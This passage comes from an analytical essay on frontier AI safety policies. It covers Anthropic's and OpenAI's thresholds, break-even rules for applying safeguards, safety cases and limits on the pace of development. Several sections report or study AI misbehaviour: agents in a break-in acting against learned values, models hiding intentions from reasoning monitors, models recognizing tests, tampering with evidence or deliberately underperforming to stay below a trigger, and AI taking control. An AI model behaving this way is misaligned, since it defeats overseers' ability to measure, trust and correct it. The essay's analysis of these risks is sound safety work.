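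Even so, the rewrite changed the default. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. Most of the time, nobody knows what competitors are doing, and in those cases the policy now favors continuing instead of caution.

Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still answer for breaking its promise. Mowshowitz also prefers that the company abandon the policy openly now rather than quietly later. Both think Anthropic has made its future promises less believable. This is a problem for anyone proposing a final trigger, which is useful only if people expect the developer to obey it. Mowshowitz has promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever takes a long pause that significantly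 hurts its own interests.

Lifland instead sees competition as a reason for developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating a joint slowdown. If negotiations failed, developers would resume work as slowly as they could without losing to China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about whether an early pause would make an agreement more likely, and no past case settles that.

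### A simple rule for deciding

The earlier comparison of costs and harms assumed that safeguards work perfectly. A slightly better rule is to act when

p × r × L > C

Acting breaks even when p = C / (r × L), where p is the chance that the model has reached the dangerous level, C is the cost of acting, r is the share of the harm that the safeguards would prevent, and L is the loss if nobody acts.

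If C = 1 and L = 1,000, the break-even chance for safeguards that prevent half the harm (r = 0.5) is 1 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 0.2%. For safeguards that prevent only 5% (r = 0.05), it is 1 / (0.05 × 1,000), or 2%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a developer needs to know how well its safeguards work before deciding how early to apply them. No developer can yet keep out a determined leading state, so r may be very low for some kinds of theft.

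The answer also depends on whose losses the developer counts. The table adds a case in which the developer counts only its own share of the harm, assumed here to be 1%.

| Share of harm prevented | Break-even chance, counting everyone's losses | Break-even chance, counting only the company's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 20% |
| 5% | 2% | Never worth acting |

A safeguard can therefore be an excellent bargain for society and a terrible one for the company that has to pay for it.

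The rule leaves out the option of waiting for better information. Suppose p is 1% and r is 0.5. Acting now has an expected net benefit of 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 − 1, or 4. A developer that waits for a perfect test and acts only if the danger is real almost always saves the cost of acting, but some of the preventable harm may happen before it acts. Waiting is better only if less than about 20% of that harm happens first. When p is 0.3%, closer to the break-even point, the limit rises to about 66%. Above the last measurable threshold, though, a developer may have no reason to expect a better test soon.

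Rivals' responses also affect whether acting early is worthwhile. If acting alone helps careless competitors and adds an expected loss of R, the benefit has to exceed C + R. With R = 4, the break-even chances rise fivefold, from 0.2% to 1% and from 2% to 10%. If rivals follow the developer's example instead, R is negative and the case for acting early is stronger. The collective-action argument is a claim about the size of R, which nobody has measured.

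The rule also doesn't account for the effect of earlier false alarms. At a break-even chance of 0.2%, 499 out of 500 alarms would be false. That may be acceptable to avoid a loss of 1,000, but people stop taking alarms seriously long before the five-hundredth. If each false alarm made the safeguards 10% less effective because staff followed them less carefully, ten false alarms would leave them about 35% as effective as they were originally. The break-even chance would then rise to almost 0.6%. A final trigger should go off only once, so this matters most if the developer keeps moving it to a higher threshold as tests improve.

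### Lighter safeguards at earlier thresholds

A developer could reduce the burden of acting early by applying less demanding safeguards first and keeping the demanding ones for the final trigger. Anthropic suggested thresholds for phasing in safeguards this way in February 2026 and again in July, but had still not added any for AI research.

Suppose a light package costs 0.05 and prevents 10% of the harm, while the full package costs 1 and prevents 50%. The light package is worthwhile when the risk exceeds 0.05%. Adding the rest of the full package costs another 0.95 and prevents another 40% of the harm, so it becomes worthwhile at about 0.24%. The developer can start with the light package at a much lower risk, and a false alarm that triggers only that package costs a twentieth as much as one that triggers the full package.

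Keeping full records of what AI agents do and preparing for SL5 would both suit an early threshold. Preparation doesn't protect a model immediately, but it gives a developer more time to finish the safeguards before they are needed. GovAI suggests other fairly undemanding commitments, such as minimum staffing or investment for safety goals and board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic should ideally require outside review at a somewhat lower threshold than it does now, and attributes the current position partly to lack of time.

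Anthropic's experience also favors targets that staff can reach. Making its filters harder to defeat was difficult but achievable, and many teams worked together on it. As Karnofsky describes it, protection against states seemed so remote that staff could either try long shots or make gradual improvements and hope they wouldn't need the full protection soon. An early threshold could give staff an intermediate target, such as a working isolated network for one team.

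This brings back some of the tiers that the final trigger was supposed to replace, but they lie below the last measurable threshold, where developers can still test whether a model has reached them. Anthropic's old complaint that thresholds don't fall naturally into levels still applies, so a developer would have to choose the early thresholds separately for each ability.

A more serious worry is that a company could keep using the lighter safeguards indefinitely by arguing that no test has shown its model to be past the final trigger. The company can prevent this by committing in advance to apply the strongest safeguards whenever its tests can no longer rule out that the model has passed that trigger.

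## False reassurance above the last threshold

A developer that commits to the strongest safeguards whenever its tests cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold can no longer use weak tests to avoid those safeguards. But people may still infer too much from the trigger, both before and after a model reaches it.

### When "not yet crossed" sounds like "safe"

A threshold divides models into two groups, but AI takes over research gradually. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports that in early September OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If all of that work was research and an agent's day was worth as much as a person's, OpenAI would have 4.1 times the labor its people supply alone. On Cotra's assumption that labor and experiments matter equally, algorithms would improve about twice as fast (√4.1), and overall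 progress would be about 1.5 times as fast. If an agent's day was worth only a quarter of a person's, overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast. In either case, OpenAI would be far below its top threshold of a fivefold speed-up, yet it would gain two to six months of extra progress every year.

Anthropic's statements in 2026 show how much the position of a threshold can affect what readers conclude. In August the company told the public only that its research had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. Twelve weeks later, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Someone who read both could easily conclude that the pace had jumped in between, but according to Brinsa, Anthropic's private estimate in August was already just below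 2.

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examine five companies' frameworks, dating from December 2023 to March 2025, and find this kind of overconfidence across the industry. They wrote the piece for a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series whose authors speak for themselves, not for the institute. A test gives a lower bound on a model's ability, because someone may later get more out of the same model, but the companies write as if the measured ability were the real one. To show this, Collman and colleagues add the missing qualifiers to the companies' sentences. For example, they change Google DeepMind's phrase about models that "pose risks of severe harm" to refer to models that the company *assesses* to pose such risks.

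They also want each company to estimate the chance that it fails to anticipate a dangerous ability, the chance that it fails to detect one, the chance that it cannot provide adequate protection, and the risk that remains after all its safeguards. A threshold test mainly helps with detection. If the three kinds of failure were independent and each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be 14%, nearly three times the chance of a detection failure alone.

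Part of this criticism is out of date. Anthropic now publishes an overall assessment of risk along with its position relative to each threshold, and has promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as risky. But it grades risk in words such as "low" and "very low", which nobody can add up or compare with a numerical limit. Companies might object that critics would attack any number they gave. Collman and colleagues reply that inviting such criticism is largely the reason to publish a number, since people can only correct an estimate they can see.

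This is probably the easiest misreading to prevent. A developer can publish its estimate and the range around it, rather than only whether the estimate is above or below the threshold.

### Safeguards tested only on today's models

The "strongest safeguards" are only the strongest so far, and developers have tested them only on existing models. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a reason to doubt that the results will carry over to more capable models. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents respected a limit against deceiving people to get access, but otherwise acted against values they had learned in other settings. Pachocki considers how values generalize to new settings the fundamental challenge of alignment, and OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of it.

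Monitoring a model's written reasoning, one of the main safeguards, is also getting weaker as models improve. OpenAI avoids training directly on this reasoning so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it. Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do much more without writing it out. A developer could therefore apply the same monitoring to two successive models and get less protection with the second.

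Amodei is more hopeful and believes the right choices can make the risks very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts his broader claim without arguing for it.

Anthropic's August risk report considers eight ways in which a misaligned current model could cause lasting damage, such as hiding flaws in code to help a later model, and explains in detail why each is unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. In his commentary on the report, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that success against these eight would be good evidence about other dangers only if Anthropic had not prepared for those eight specifically, just as a test is more informative when the student has not seen the questions. Collman and colleagues go further and claim that against a system that is very good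 at finding gaps, covering 99% of the possible attacks can mean a 1% rate of successful defense. That illustrative figure assumes an attacker that nearly always finds the gap. It is too pessimistic for most present-day misuse, but less so for a model that is better at hacking than the people guarding it.

Developers can fairly reply that they do not promise complete safety and that imperfect safeguards still reduce risk. Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced". However, readers of a policy that promises "the strongest safeguards" may never reach that caveat. Most of the safeguards also become less reliable as models improve. A halt to development is an exception, because it prevents the developer from building the more capable model.

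### Models that recognize tests

Developers also rely on evidence that a model may be able to influence. Anthropic acknowledges that once AI can automate research, it may also do much of the risk analysis and tamper with the evidence.

This kind of reliance has already begun on a small scale. The August risk report includes an official review by Claude, Anthropic's model. According to Mowshowitz, the review raised a concern he shares, that a company that knows what it will measure is likely to improve the measurement instead of the thing it cares about. Claude's criticism of its developer's report is mildly encouraging, but a reader cannot tell from one criticism whether a model has reported every flaw it found or left out the most important ones.

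A model that recognizes a test may behave well only until the test is over. Anthropic argues that this only partly undermines its assessments of a model's goals. Mowshowitz thinks the damage could be considerable, and much worse if the model is dangerous. A dangerous model has much more reason than a harmless one to behave differently under observation, so the tests are least reliable when the model is dangerous.

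Deliberate underperformance could also keep a model below the trigger. Suppose that one in five new models is past the threshold, and that the tests clear 5% of those models by mistake and 95% of the models below it. A cleared model then has about a 1.3% chance of being past the threshold. If 30% of the models past it also hold back without anyone noticing, the tests clear 33.5% of them, and the chance rises to

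(0.2 × 0.335) / (0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 8%

Nobody knows the real proportion. The clearest evidence that a leading model can hold back undetected comes from Astra, which OpenAI had instructed to do so. This doesn't show that a model would hold back without being told to. Collman and colleagues argue that researchers have sometimes discovered a worrying behavior and the model's attempt to conceal it at the same time. They conclude that developers may have little or no time in which they can detect a dangerous ability.

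A developer can compare a model's test results with its daily work. If a model does poorly on research tests but is enormously helpful to the company's researchers, staff should notice the difference. Mowshowitz agrees that developers would probably catch deliberate underperformance over time, but thinks they are less likely to notice a model that does worse because it lacks motivation, which he believes already happens to some extent.

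A model that held back everywhere would be harder to detect, but it would not be speeding up research while it did so. Daily use is therefore a reasonable check on a capability threshold, but a much poorer check on a model's goals, because a model with dangerous goals could do excellent work for months. Once a model has crossed the last threshold, its developer depends mainly on evidence about its goals.

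### Thresholds that move when a model arrives

Mowshowitz takes companies' thresholds seriously but not literally. He expects companies to get around a threshold when crossing it seems harmless, but he also expects them to treat an obviously risky model as if it had crossed the threshold.

Events in 2026 partly support Mowshowitz. Anthropic made its speed test harder to meet one week before the date by which METR thought a crossing was plausible, and OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework while Astra was awaiting release. The more flattering half of the prediction also has support. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Its AI research threshold required neither step. But the companies have not always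 given in to the temptation Mowshowitz identified. OpenAI applied its old threshold to Astra, and Anthropic announced in November that it had met its own threshold.

Developers need some freedom to change their thresholds. Mowshowitz accepts this, because a company that could never loosen a rule would have to avoid writing strict ones. This freedom matters more for a final trigger than for most rules, since better tests can raise the last measurable threshold. But it also gives a developer a respectable reason to move the trigger just as a valuable model reaches it.

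Anthropic's procedure offers only limited protection. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version of the policy by the day it takes effect, so the company could announce a looser threshold and use it on the same day. An outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good. A better rule would let stricter thresholds apply immediately and looser ones apply only to models whose training had not yet begun. The developer could then correct a bad threshold, but could not use the change to clear a model it already had.

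### What a final trigger can require next

A developer does not have to claim that its safeguards are sufficient if the final trigger also limits what it may build next. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, explains that safe development depends on being able to develop new capabilities safely, track how much risk they involve, and restrain development when necessary. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity. Above the last measurable threshold, developers have trouble tracking risk and have not shown that their methods work on more capable models, so they must rely more on restraint.

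Companies could halt until they have made a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticizes a version in which outside auditors judge the case. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than expected. A company that halts late may also have already made discoveries that thieves can use to build a dangerous model. Other companies and countries may not believe a promise to stop later.

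A final trigger partly answers the cliff comparison, because the developer stops where its tests run out, which may be well before the edge. Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. This is harder to answer. Anthropic expects that early safety cases can rely heavily on what a model cannot do, but tests can no longer support such a claim above the last measurable threshold. The developer would then face an open-ended halt and strong pressure to accept a weaker argument. Westover expects companies to carry on dangerously with a stamp of approval.

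Another rule would require a new safety case before each more capable model. Pachocki wants OpenAI to build up its safety cases step by step like this. The company could study one model closely before moving on to a slightly better one, especially if it also limited the size of each step. Anthropic's looser recommendations to the industry would let a developer cover a broad category of models with a single analysis.

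Small risks add up over a series of models. If each safety case has an independent chance q of missing a serious danger, the chance of at least one miss in n models is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For six models, the total risk is about 11% if q is 2%, and 26% if q is 5%. A developer that judges each case separately could accept every one and still take a total risk that it would have rejected at the start. It therefore needs a limit for the whole series. Collman and colleagues find that the frameworks lack something similar, an estimate of total risk. If the cases all rely on the same flawed method, their misses would not be independent, and later cases would add little protection.

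Outside bodies could also decide whether development may continue. Both leading companies support this in principle. Anthropic thinks the best system would probably have third parties decide which developers must make a safety case and whether each case is good enough. Pachocki calls for mandatory "safety bars", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on his essay, quotes Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for AI self-improvement at OpenAI. He welcomes voluntary slowdowns but warns that it is hard to rely on every company to slow down when necessary.

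Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training and use as well as commercial releases. Lifland supports this but expects many disputed judgments because the science of risk assessment is so poor. Westover worries that regulators with no clear standard might favor some companies over others. With an outside body in charge, a developer could no longer move a threshold by itself. But that body would not have better tests, and a model that can fool the developer's tests might fool the outside body's too.

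### Limits on pace

One advantage of limiting the pace of development is that nobody needs to know exactly how dangerous a model is. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed in a country or internationally. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools for pacing. But *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, and that policymakers may adopt a flawed version if no one works out a better one first.

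In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times reports that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay.

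The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic has not stopped its research, so staff can keep looking for better methods in the meantime.

The delay may still have been worthwhile for other reasons. Amodei says it helped Anthropic move more people to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is hard to judge how much those fixes matter without knowing how serious the issues were, but a company can use a six-week delay to fix many weaknesses even if the next dangerous model arrives at almost the same time.

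Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research directly but weakly limits AI improving AI. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumes that Claude might take six more generations to reach a critical level of capability, in which case the waits would total 84 days. His comparison is fair about how small the delay is, but Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, and Lifland sees some value in practicing the method. Westover would prefer a six-month wait.

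*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research, with an independent auditor checking the company's accounts. In the paper's example, the company initially uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research. Cutting that share to 15% would leave the research with less than a quarter of its former computing power. If labor and experiments matter equally, and only experiments lose computing power, algorithms would improve at about half the old pace. If AI systems did nearly all of the research and lost computing power in the same proportion as experiments, the pace would fall to about a quarter.

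The table compares the AI Futures Project's estimates of these measures' effects. The estimates concern different milestones, so the delays are only roughly comparable.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Start pretraining at least six weeks late | In effect at Anthropic | 2 to 3 days, to dangerous capabilities |
| Wait 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research | Anthropic is trying it | About 2 weeks, to full automation of AI research |
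| Wait 60 to 90 days | Amodei proposes it for legislation | About 2 months, to full automation of AI research |
| Limit capabilities research to 15% of computing power from January 2027 | Larsen and Dean propose it | About a year, to an intelligence explosion |

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve themselves at a rapidly rising pace. Larsen and Dean think even a year's delay would probably not prevent AI from taking control, and they want governments to use the time to agree on something more lasting. Limits on pace can themselves falsely reassure people who mistake a delay for a solution.

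Anthropic plans to publish a framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It has promised to explain why if it decides not to publish one. In the October roadmap that set this date, the company acknowledged that rules against deploying dangerous models may also need to address the pace of development. The postponed training run is also due to start in January, so Anthropic may begin it before the framework is public.

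OpenAI has been less specific. In an essay, Pachocki writes that he believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared safety bars exist, and says OpenAI will hold back further scaling by itself if necessary. But he writes that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. The essay gives no level of capability, date or amount of computing at which the company would slow down, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is keeping its word.

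### Writing down levels that nobody can measure

A developer could try to avoid false reassurance by defining higher tiers even though it has no tests for them. Readers would then see that the danger continues past the final trigger, and the developer could describe the safeguards it expects to need. Staff would also have a reason to look for better tests.

But a higher tier also implies that the developer will know when a model reaches it. If the policy applies the tier only after the developer determines that a model has reached it, no model may ever trigger it. Each new model would officially remain below the tier, and the developer could hold back its strictest safeguards until it made a finding it has no way to make. If the developer instead has to show that a model has not reached the tier, the tier becomes a final trigger in practice. Unmeasurable tiers would therefore probably add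 to false reassurance under the first rule and make little difference under the second.

Leaving such dangers out of the policy would be worse. Collman and colleagues criticize Anthropic for recognizing the danger of highly persuasive AI but excluding it from its commitments because it did not understand the danger well enough. They prefer the practice of the petroleum industry, where a company formally documents each known risk, and management either accepts it or plans how to reduce it. An AI developer could keep a public list of dangers it cannot measure, with an estimated probability for each and the name of the executive who accepted the risk. Because accepting a risk does not reduce it, the developer should also specify what it will not do while a danger remains on the list, such as train a larger model.
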